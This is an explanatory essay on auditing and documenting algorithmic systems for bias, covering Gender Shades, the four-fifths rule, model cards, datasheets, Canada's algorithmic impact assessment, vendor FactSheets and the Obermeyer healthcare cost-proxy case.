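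The agencies called this a rule of thumb for spotting serious discrepancies, not a legal definition of discrimination. One reason is that the ratio does not account for the number of applicants. If an employer selected 39 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio would be 0.78 and the tool would fail, although a fair process would produce a gap at least that wide more than one time in ten. If the employer instead selected 400 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, the ratio would be 0.8 and the tool would pass, although chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 times. Under the guidelines, agencies could act on a smaller difference if it was statistically and practically significant, and could overlook a larger one that rested on a handful of people.

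The ratio can also look acceptable when a tool selects nearly everyone. If a tool selects 98% of men and 80% of women, the impact ratio is about 0.82, but the tool rejects women ten times as often as men.

An impact ratio is most useful for deciding where to investigate further. A low ratio does not decide a lawsuit, because an employer can defend a test by showing that it is relevant to the job. The federal government has also retreated from enforcing disparate impact law since 2025.

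### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known algorithmic audit, used a test set with known labels to examine commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified photographed faces as male or female. Joy Buolamwini was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft Research, so Gebru worked for one of the companies they tested.

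In two existing test sets of photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a classifier could fail badly on darker faces and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin tones and high proportions of women in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker.

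The three products were between 88% and 94% accurate overall, but their errors fell disproportionately on darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the photographs and at least 61% of each product's mistakes. Microsoft's software misclassified 20.8% of these women and IBM's misclassified 34.7%, while none of the three products misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs could explain this pattern, since the portraits from the African parliaments were generally of lower quality. They looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and included many lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, and found the same pattern. Microsoft's software made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

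*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same three products in August 2018 and added one each from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
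| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | 0.0 |

All three named companies reduced their overall error rates and improved most on the group they had served worst. Amazon's product, by contrast, did about as badly on darker-skinned women as IBM's had a year earlier.

This is good evidence, but not proof, that naming companies works. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. The timing, however, suggests that the audit had an influence. The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, before naming them publicly, and IBM released a new version 66 days later. Microsoft and Face++ followed within about six months. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced their updates.

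IBM's announcement also shows why supporters want outsiders to do the measuring. The company ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software had more than 99% confidence. Neither figure was false, but a customer who saw only IBM's would have had a much better impression of the product.

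The improvement was also narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM's attempt to collect more varied data caused a separate problem, because the company took people's photographs from Flickr without asking them.

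These results describe products that have since been withdrawn or restricted. IBM left the facial recognition market in June 2020, during the protests over racial justice in the United States. Amazon stopped selling its product to the police for a year and later extended the pause. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that from June 2022 new customers could no longer use the company's software to infer gender, age or emotional state, because such guesses could lead to stereotyping or the unfair denial of services. Microsoft made this decision after it had almost eliminated the errors that Buolamwini and Gebru found.

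### What auditors have and haven't studied

In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 academic audits from 2012 to 2020, all of systems in public use. Of these, 29 looked for distortion, such as a search engine favouring one party's news. Another 21 looked for discrimination, seven for wrong predictions or classifications, and five for misuse of personal data or other people's content.

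Audits have sometimes shown that suspicions were exaggerated. Most of those that tested whether personalised search and news trap users in echo chambers found little such effect, though many people had feared it. Supporters can fairly count this in favour of measuring outcomes, since the results can ease concerns about a system as well as confirm them.

But the coverage was uneven. Thirty studies audited Google and eight audited Facebook, while only two examined language software and only one looked for discrimination in criminal justice. Bandy also wanted more work on advertising and on people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group, such as the darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*. A few researchers had tested how job sites rank candidates, but none had audited a tool like Workday's that screens applications for an employer.

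Access probably explains much of this. Anyone can type a query into Google, and in almost half of the studies researchers collected results from a public service. Only four involved reading a system's code. Outside measurement may be very dependable where outsiders have access, but they can't access many of the systems used to decide who gets a job or a loan.

Bandy also warns that an auditor can almost always find a measure that makes a system look unfair, just as a company can usually find one that makes it look fair. So people who rely on an outside audit still have to trust the auditor's choice of measure. An auditor who explains that choice and publishes her data at least lets others check it. Buolamwini and Gebru described their method in enough detail for others to rebuild their test.

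### When somebody acts on the findings

Supporters accept that an audit only produces information for others to act on, but argue that a journalist, judge or regulator can do little about a harm nobody has documented.

How often a forum acts seems to depend on who carries out the audit. Birhane and colleagues found that journalists' audits had the most consequences. Audits by civil society groups also often led to change, usually through lawsuits, while the effects of academic audits were frequently unclear. Most academics only published their measurements, whereas journalists and campaigners named a target and publicized their findings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to academics, though, because Birhane and colleagues compared all the academic papers they collected with the work of ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets for this kind of journalism.

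Facebook's housing adverts show how long the process can take. In October 2016 ProPublica reported that advertisers could exclude people by race. Facebook changed its tools and in 2019 introduced Special Ad Audiences, which was supposed to find people similar to an advertiser's customers without using attributes such as race or gender. Academic auditors found that its audiences were still skewed. In June 2022 the company settled with the Department of Justice, agreeing to stop using the tool for housing adverts and to let an outside reviewer check its new system. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, which was trivial for Facebook but the most the law allowed.

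Press coverage can bring change much faster. Oregon had spent four years on a pilot of a tool for predicting child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a story about such tools. A US senator contacted the state's Department of Human Services to ask about racial bias, and within two weeks of the story the department decided to end the pilot.

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms and found that organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems, mostly by choice. Critics who attracted a lot of public attention were more likely to get a prompt reply. These campaigns were well documented, so complaints in general probably succeed much less often.

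Courts and regulators could force organisations that refused to listen to act, but those cases took years and were expensive. In Idaho, lawyers challenging an algorithm that had cut disabled people's care budgets spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time before they won a settlement. Most organisations that dropped an algorithm did not revisit its past decisions, but this settlement guaranteed that the people affected would get their original budgets back. Arkansas used a similar algorithm to cut the hours of care that disabled people received at home, and abandoned it after a state court ruled against it. The state later paid $460,000 to three of the people whose care it had cut, and nothing to hundreds of others.

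## The case for documentation and assessment inside organisations

Arkansas's algorithm had already cut people's hours of home care by the time a court ruled against it. Supporters of internal assessment want organisations to find such faults before release, when a repair might take a few weeks and nobody has been hurt. They also think employees are the best people to look, because an outsider can usually only feed inputs to a system and see the outputs, while an employee can inspect the training data and ask an engineer why she chose a particular measure of success.

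Amazon built experimental recruiting software using ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015, according to a Reuters investigation, the company had realised that the software marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers corrected that fault but couldn't be sure there were no others, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team. Recruiters looked at the software's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Outsiders could hardly have caught the problem so early, but they also knew nothing about it until Reuters reported it in 2018, using anonymous sources.

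Supporters of documentation want companies to write such discoveries down in a form that other people can use.

### Datasheets and model cards

Electronics manufacturers publish a datasheet for each component, with its test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that dataset creators do the same, and wrote seven groups of questions for them to answer.

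The creators first explain why they made the dataset and who paid for the work. Under composition, they describe what each entry represents, what is missing, and how the data divides into groups such as age or gender. Under collection, they explain how they obtained the data and whether the people in it knew and consented. They then record how they cleaned and labelled it. The last three sections cover the data's uses, including tasks nobody should use it for; its distribution; and its maintenance, including who will correct errors.

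A buyer of the mole-rating software would have learned from the answers about the dataset's composition that most of the photographs showed light skin. The company might also have noticed this itself, since Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data. They oppose automating the answers because the effort of writing them is meant to make people think.

The researchers tried drafts of the datasheet with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, so the researchers spread those questions through the other sections. On the advice of lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. They still warn that a candid datasheet can expose its creators to legal risk.

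For model cards, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, suggest one or two pages with nine sections:

- model details, such as the developer, version and licence
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors that might affect performance, such as skin type, camera or lighting
- metrics, and why the developer chose them
- evaluation data
- training data, or at least its rough make-up if the details are secret
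- quantitative analyses, with results for each group and for combinations of groups
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

Mitchell and colleagues use a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to explain why model cards should report results for combinations of groups, such as Black women. The court reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, since it hired women as secretaries and Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. A model card that gave one error rate for women and another for Black people could similarly hide a high error rate for Black women.

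Mitchell and colleagues also wrote a sample card for a model that rates how "toxic" online comments are. Its first version performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. A customer who had read only the newer results could have been badly misled about the older product, so developers need to update the card with every release. The card's accuracy also depends on its writer's integrity. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using cards together with outside audits.

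### An internal audit in five stages

Documents are more useful if somebody has to read them before launch. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an internal audit to ensure this (*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, 2020). A dedicated team of employees checks a product against the company's declared principles, and its findings can lead the company to abandon the product. They illustrate the process with two imaginary clients of a consultancy, one wanting a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and the other wanting to screen for child abuse.

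The first stage is scoping, in which the auditors work out what could go wrong, with as little contact with the system as possible. The product team gives them its requirements document and a statement of its principles. The auditors produce an ethical review of the proposed use, with help from independent experts and people from marginalised groups. They also produce a social impact assessment, which covers who might be harmed and how badly.

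During mapping, the auditors find out who is building what. They draw up a stakeholder map, a list of contacts and diagrams of the system and its development, review the existing records, and write up interviews with the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. A false alarm from the abuse-screening tool might separate a family, and a missed case might lead to a child's death. The photo booth might not work for autistic customers, or for people whose culture discourages smiling for photographs.

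In the next stage, artifact collection, the auditors use a checklist to confirm that the product team has produced the expected documents, including datasheets and model cards. They can make the team write any that are missing. In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under.

During testing, the auditors try to make the system fail. They record the results of these adversarial tests, then draw up an ethical risk analysis chart that ranks risks by likelihood and severity.

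In the final stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and update the failure analysis. They agree a plan with the engineers to reduce the risks, write a summary report, and gather all the records into a design history file, an idea borrowed from the medical device industry. The photo booth can go ahead once the engineers have added more varied faces to its training data and customers can choose whether to switch the feature on. The consultancy may cancel the abuse tool.

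A power to cancel would be very valuable, but these clients are invented, so the example doesn't show how often a real company would use it. Raji and colleagues also leave open which systems should be audited and how small a gap between groups is acceptable. They acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they are checking, and that an audit can become reputation management. Timnit Gebru, one of Raji's co-authors, left Google in December 2020 after managers asked for a paper on the risks of large language models to be withdrawn. Gebru says the company fired her, while Google says she resigned. Whichever is right, an employee who writes an unwelcome assessment has more to lose than an outsider.

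### Impact assessments

Governments began requiring impact assessments for building projects long before anyone proposed them for algorithms. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), from the American research institute Data & Society, compares five established kinds of impact assessment and finds ten components in all of them. One of its examples is Anadarko Petroleum's 2014 plan to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming.

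The assessment drew its legitimacy from the National Environmental Policy Act. The actor was Anadarko, and the forum was the Bureau of Land Management, which could refuse a permit. The catalysing event was Anadarko's application to build on federal land, and the time frame required an assessment before construction. The public had access to the report and was consulted through a comment period. The assessors were consultants hired by Anadarko. Their method was to survey the soil, water and wildlife, compare the project's likely effects with those of a smaller project and of no project, and grade the impacts accordingly. The tenth component, harms and redress, covered how to limit the damage. In other cases, people have gone to court over an inadequate assessment.

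Anadarko paid the assessors, as a company pays its internal auditors. But a government agency read their work, and anyone who objected to the wells could read it too.

Assessments by technology companies often lack this outside forum. In 2018 Facebook hired consultants to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, after more than half a million Rohingya people had fled to Bangladesh. Facebook published the report, but no authority could make the company act on its recommendations. Like Bovens, Data & Society therefore doesn't count voluntary disclosures as accountability, though it thinks they can have important effects. It also warns that the "impacts" an assessor measures only stand in for the harms people suffer.

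### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has one of the best-developed public schemes. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results before they put an automated decision system into use. The requirement applies even if the system only assists an official who makes the final decision.

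The assessment is an online questionnaire in which each answer carries a weight, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Answers about risks, such as the kind of decision and the data involved, add up to a raw impact score. Answers about safeguards, such as privacy measures and ways to appeal, add up to a mitigation score. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the department can deduct 15% from the raw score. The system is then placed in one of four levels based on its final score as a share of the highest possible score, with each level covering a quarter of the range.

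The table gives some of the main requirements as the directive stood in April 2024.

| Level | Expected effect | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | None | System may decide alone | None |
| 2 | Moderate | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| 3 | High, hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person must decide | Head of the department |
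| 4 | Very high, irreversible | At least two experts | A person must decide | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

For levels 2 to 4, departments could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. They also had to tell people about the automation and, at the two highest levels, publish a description of how the system worked.

One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine learning system for managing employment insurance work. The system had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which was too low to earn a deduction from the raw score. It was still rated level 1, so the department did not have to arrange peer review or give notice.

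Unlike datasheets and model cards, this scheme attaches consequences to the answers. But the department answers the questions about its own project, and a lower score means less work. A system that scores 55% for risk is at level 3. If the department reports enough safeguards, the deduction brings the score below 50%, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the score measures only whether the department reports having them. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the officials in charge call the assessment a work in progress.

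### What developers write down

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, encourages them to attach documentation called model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. About 43% had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers then used keywords to check which sections developers had filled in.

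| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly explained how they had built a model, and rarely how well it worked or where it failed. When they did report results, they tended to give a single figure for the whole test set and leave out the comparison between groups that Mitchell and colleagues most wanted. Over time, a growing share of model cards covered training, while the shares covering limitations and evaluation fell.

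Many of these models were probably hobby projects, and a keyword search can miss a limitation that a developer mentions under another heading. The figures are also four years old. Still, more than half of even the most popular models had no section on limitations.

About 85% of the sections on environmental impact came from tools that built the model and filled in part of the card automatically. Automation completes more sections, but it removes the reflection that Gebru and colleagues hoped for.

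The largest AI companies have far more staff to write documentation, but they don't reliably publish more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores them out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies rather than greater secrecy. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens once people use the models.

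### What vendors tell public buyers

Documentation should work best when a customer asks for it before paying. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

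Vendors explained the purpose of their products fairly well, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for this. For their descriptions of training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Vendors reported no performance results in 21 FactSheets, although 18 of these mentioned a performance measure. No vendor reported a test on a public dataset, which would have let buyers compare products.

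Many answers read like advertising. One vendor promised to "revolutionize government operations". Another, when asked about performance, said that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent, a figure that doesn't measure how often the reports are wrong.

The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes FactSheets in a searchable register, so vendors see them as a way to find customers, but competitors can read them too. One vendor did not want to disclose its methods because "that's our edge". Some buyers also weren't asking for technical detail. Other vendors had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it had been trained on, so the lack of disclosure behind the low transparency index scores affects them too.

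Government agencies also fall short when they have to document their own systems. US federal agencies publish inventories of how they use AI. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, October 2026) concluded that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. The department sells nothing, so a wish to attract customers can't be the only reason for poor documentation.

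### Does documentation change decisions?

Some evidence suggests that documentation changes what engineers notice. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while they worked. The eleven who also had a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The study was small and covered a single task, and an engineer who notices a problem may still face pressure from a manager to launch.

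Liang and colleagues tested whether documentation affects downloads by writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. They compared the models' downloads over the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. In a batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2% in both groups. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the second batch, but together the two results are weak evidence that documentation increases downloads.

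Downloads are also an odd measure of success for a safety document, because a model card can succeed by discouraging people from using an unsuitable model, which would lower downloads.

It is easier to improve a team's documentation than its decisions. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes a tool that prompts data scientists to complete a model card as they work, particularly the parts on ethics. A laboratory study found that the tool improved their documentation. But a team could document a harmful model well and still release it, and none of these studies followed a system after release to see whether documentation had prevented harm.

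### Marketing that somebody can check

Supporters see some value in self-reports even if they are self-serving marketing, because they commit the company to a version of events. Raji and colleagues argue that internal audits leave records that outside auditors can use later, and Mitchell and colleagues hope that people affected by a model can use its model card to seek a remedy.

IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias and trained on millions of faces. In a December 2024 case, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had used images of only about 100,000 people and had no adequate evidence for its claim about bias. IntelliVision settled, agreeing not to misrepresent its software's accuracy or its performance across groups. The commission could act because the company had made specific claims in public. It would have had much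 less to challenge if IntelliVision had promised only "thoughtful design", as one vendor did in its FactSheet.

Kuehnert and colleagues defend FactSheets on different grounds, as a good way to start a conversation with vendors, though they advise governments not to rely on them to judge a product's quality. If a vendor says it controls bias through "mandatory human review", the buyer can ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the software. One official said a vendor had been more open because it did not expect its answers to be used against it. The researchers' partnership with the coalition may have made them more sympathetic to its approach, but their low scores for the FactSheets suggest they were willing to criticise it.

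These two defences conflict. A vendor that expects a friendly conversation may admit that its tool performs badly for older applicants, but will be more careful if Derek Mobley's lawyers might read its answer. Workday has kept its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match from them by claiming legal privilege.

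## The case that these tools miss the harm by design

Even if Workday published bias tests showing that Candidate Skills Match rates people of every age equally well, Derek Mobley's lawyers wouldn't know what recruiters did with the ratings or how many people gave up on the application form. Critics of standards of care, audits and documentation think such gaps come from how people design the checks. Whoever decides what to check usually chooses the software, because it is much easier to examine than a workplace.

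The critics disagree about the remedy. Some want wider audits that also examine the people who use a system and the people it affects. Others think audits help entrench systems that governments should restrict or ban, and that wider audits might entrench them further by being more convincing.

### A fair tool in an unfair setting

Computer science students learn to describe a program by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it. This habit, called abstraction, lets programmers reuse the same code for different jobs. But Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that abstraction fails when the aim is fairness. In their view, fairness belongs to a social setting, such as a court or a job market, so it makes no sense to call a model fair on its own.

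Suppose a court's software recommends pretrial release for 70 of every 100 Black defendants and 70 of every 100 white ones. An auditor who looks only at the software finds equal treatment. But a judge makes the decision. If she releases all 70 of the recommended white defendants and only 50 of the recommended Black ones, the impact ratio is 50 ÷ 70, or about 0.71, despite the software's equal recommendations. As Selbst and colleagues point out, judges do not follow risk scores consistently, so a vendor can't guarantee a small racial gap without knowing how judges behave.

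In *Making Algorithms Public*, Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024) borrow a comparison from two statisticians who wrote about how hard it is to make a biased coin for a class. When a coin toss is unfair, the cause is usually the person throwing it. An auditor could examine the coin or watch the throw, but neither would tell her whether a coin toss should settle the question at all.

Selbst and colleagues call the mistake in the court example the framing trap, and they describe four more. Designers fall into the portability trap when they move software to a new setting, even from one court to another, without checking that the same idea of fairness applies there. The formalism trap is to treat fairness as a formula. Even if an employer shows that a test with a low impact ratio is relevant to the job, an American applicant can reply that a less discriminatory test would have worked as well.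 The ripple effect trap is to overlook how people change once the software arrives. A judge who sees risk scores all day may start to care more about dangerousness, which the software predicts, than about rehabilitation, which it doesn't. The solutionism trap is to assume that software must be the answer.

An auditor can't study a whole society, but Selbst and colleagues suggest examining at least one social part of a system along with the technical part, such as the judge's decisions along with the risk scores. This is a fairly modest demand here, since courts record their decisions. Testing the software alone is still worthwhile because a biased score could do damage in almost any courtroom, but such a test can't show that the court treats defendants fairly.

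### Which harms can anyone count?

An auditor who wants to widen an audit needs some idea of what else to look for. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorted the harms into five kinds. Many of the review's researchers worked at Google, and they wrote mainly for people who build systems and know little about harm. The table gives an example of each kind from the review.

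| Kind of harm | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces demeaning or false beliefs about a group | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of Black women |
| Allocative | A system withholds jobs, money or services from a group | Recruitment software ranks men's CVs above other people's |
| Quality of service | A system works less well for a group | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
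| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people or takes away someone's control | A woman who has left a controlling partner finds that a second person is using her car's app |
| Social system | Systems damage institutions, culture or the environment | Automated accounts give a false impression of public agreement and sway votes |

Allocative harm is the easiest to count. The employer, or an auditor with its hiring records, could compare groups after every hiring round, though comparisons of small groups might need a year or more of data. The records leave out people who never saw the job advertised. They also leave out losses that build up over time, such as those of a person who keeps missing out on promotion because software rejected her for her first job. A researcher would have to follow the same people for many years to count those losses.

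An outsider can test quality of service without the company's records. She can collect recordings of speakers from several groups, run them through the speech recognition software and have error rates within days. But error rates leave out part of the harm. In one study that Shelby and colleagues cite, Black users described changing how they spoke so that the software would understand them. This takes extra effort from users, and it makes the company's own figures look better because the software receives speech it can handle. A researcher could measure the effort by asking people to keep diaries for a few weeks, but could easily miss people who had given up on the software.

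Only part of representational harm is easy to count. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that searches for names more common among Black people brought up more adverts containing the word "arrest". Anyone with a browser can run a similar test in an afternoon, though they would have to repeat it as the results change. Finding out how years of such adverts affect someone's sense of belonging takes interviews or surveys, and even then it would be hard to separate the effect of the adverts from that of everything else the person has seen.

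Audits that count errors can themselves contribute to representational harm. For Shelby and colleagues, such harm includes treating social categories as natural facts, as software does when it sorts every face into male or female. *Gender Shades* graded companies' products on how accurately they did this sorting, so a product could have scored 100% and still mislabelled every non-binary person who used it.

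Interpersonal harm usually comes to light one case at a time. The car app in the table may have worked as its designers intended, in which case a test of its accuracy would find nothing wrong. The manufacturer could count the cars with a second app user, but it couldn't tell an abusive former partner from a helpful husband. The police, women's refuges and the company's own support staff are better placed to tell the difference. They would need to pool reports over several years, and would still miss victims who never found out why the air conditioning kept switching off.

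Harms to social systems vary more than other harms in how easy they are to measure. A company can read its electricity and water meters every month, so some environmental harm is easier to count than discrimination. Political polarisation is among the hardest harms to measure. Shelby and colleagues say that people often feel societal harms indirectly, and that these harms need not come from a single incident. To measure one company's contribution to polarisation, national statisticians or academics would need surveys from before and after its product appeared, probably a decade apart, and a convincing estimate of what would have happened without it.

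Somebody could count a large part of most of these harms, so critics go too far if they say that nobody can. But an auditor with a few weeks and one company's data often could not. Timing matters too. Watkins, Moss and colleagues observe in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that an assessment before launch has to rely on existing information, such as earlier uses of similar systems and measurements in test environments. Such an assessment could predict an unequal error rate reasonably well, but would be much worse at predicting how an abuser might use the product.

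Some auditors go beyond the easy cases. Almost half of the audits in Bandy's review looked for distortion in news or search results, which is closer to a societal harm than to an allocative one. Shelby and colleagues also worry that their own list may stop people who rely on it from imagining harms it leaves out.

### When the measure drifts from the harm

An organisation that can't count a harm directly will usually count something close to it. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) describe an "impact" as this kind of substitute. The organisation and its overseers agree to measure the impact in place of the harm done to a person, partly because they can compare impacts across projects.

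Environmental assessors, for example, estimate how much pollution a project will add to a river. They don't measure harms such as a child falling ill or a family no longer swimming there, so the estimate is useful only if somebody has connected the pollution to those harms. Metcalf and colleagues describe how experts can make that connection. A chemist traces a poison through groundwater, a doctor knows what it does to the body, and a psychologist knows how it affects children's learning. If one of them is missing, an assessor may approve a harmful project in good faith. Regulators once permitted levels of lead exposure that researchers later linked to cognitive and behavioural problems in children.

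Impacts such as pollution and gaps in selection rates are real, and Metcalf and colleagues do not dispute that. They worry that improving the measure will replace reducing the harm. They cite Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A vendor whose only target is an impact ratio of 0.8 might adjust its scores to reach it without fixing an inaccessible application form. The people harmed most also tend to have the least say over what an assessor measures.

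Facebook's assessment of its role in Myanmar shows how much an impact assessment can leave out about the harm that prompted it. Facebook's consultants followed international guidelines and assessed effects on listed rights, such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. Under security, they noted that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report mentioned genocide only twice and did not mention the flight of the Rohingya at all. Someone who read only the report could have missed the main reason for commissioning it. Still, the assessment and public pressure led Facebook to remove accounts linked to the Myanmar military.

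Companies that judge themselves have the most freedom to let a measure drift, because they can gradually decide what a vague rule requires. Metcalf and colleagues therefore want assessors to defend their choice of measure to an outside forum, with evidence from several disciplines and from the people affected. That would make assessments slower and more expensive, and a regulator that oversees hundreds of systems would still need a stand-in measure to compare them.

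### The algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known example of a stand-in that went wrong comes from American hospitals, many of which used commercial software to find patients with complex needs who could get extra help from a special programme. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care. Cost was a plausible stand-in for need, since sick people generally cost more and hospitals keep good records of their bills. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients had less access to care.

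Checking the software's accuracy would miss this, as a simplified example shows. Suppose care for a white patient with four chronic illnesses costs $10,000 a year, while care for a Black patient with the same illnesses costs $8,000 because she finds it harder to see a doctor. Care for a Black patient with five illnesses costs $10,000. Software that predicts cost perfectly gives the same score to the white patient with four illnesses and the Black patient with five. An auditor who compares predicted costs with actual costs finds no error for either group and passes the software.

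The real figures were close to these. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8, while the two groups' costs were similar.

A comparison of selection rates would have missed the problem too. Black patients made up about 12% of the study and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so the software selected them at roughly one and a half times the rate of white patients. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule might have concluded that the software was unfair to white patients.

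The researchers found the fault because they compared the scores with patients' health. They had access to a large hospital's bills and medical records, including signs of uncontrolled illness. They also considered the programme's purpose and asked whether patients with the same score were equally in need. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

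The 46.5% estimate describes a selection in which Black and white patients at the cut-off are equally ill. A new prediction target might not fully achieve that, although Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute the whole rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When the researchers who produced the estimate trained their own versions of the software, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients if the software predicted cost and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions. The developer also worked with them on a version that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84% on one measure.

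Critics of audits can cite this case because an audit that accepted the software's own measure of success would have approved a system that kept care from very sick people. Defenders can reply that it took an audit to reveal this, and that the audit was fairly conventional. It involved no workshops or new theory, and the researchers simply measured a better outcome. But they needed records that few outsiders can get, and their correction only changed who qualified for extra help. Black patients would still have found it harder to see a doctor.

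### Attempts at a wider audit

Some researchers have tried to include people in the audit itself. In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Michelle Lam and colleagues (2023) studied targeted advertising by experimenting on both the adverts and the users. For a week, they recorded the adverts that appeared in the browsers of 244 paid volunteers. For the second week, they paired the volunteers at random and swapped the adverts within each pair.

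People responded better to adverts aimed at them. But within a week they were getting used to adverts aimed at someone else, which suggests that some of the apparent success of targeting comes from repetition. An audit of the targeting software could not have found this, because the change was in the users. The study was short, and it measured how well the adverts worked more than whether they hurt anyone. Still, the method could help study the slower harms on Shelby and colleagues' list if someone funded a longer study.

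Evani Radiya-Dixit and Gina Neff (2023), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, widened the audit by examining how British police used facial recognition. The researchers drew up legal and ethical standards for England and Wales with advice from academics, officials, campaigners and police organisations. The standards included whether a force consulted the communities affected and complied with human rights law. The researchers applied them to one deployment by London's Metropolitan Police and two by South Wales Police, and all three failed to meet them.

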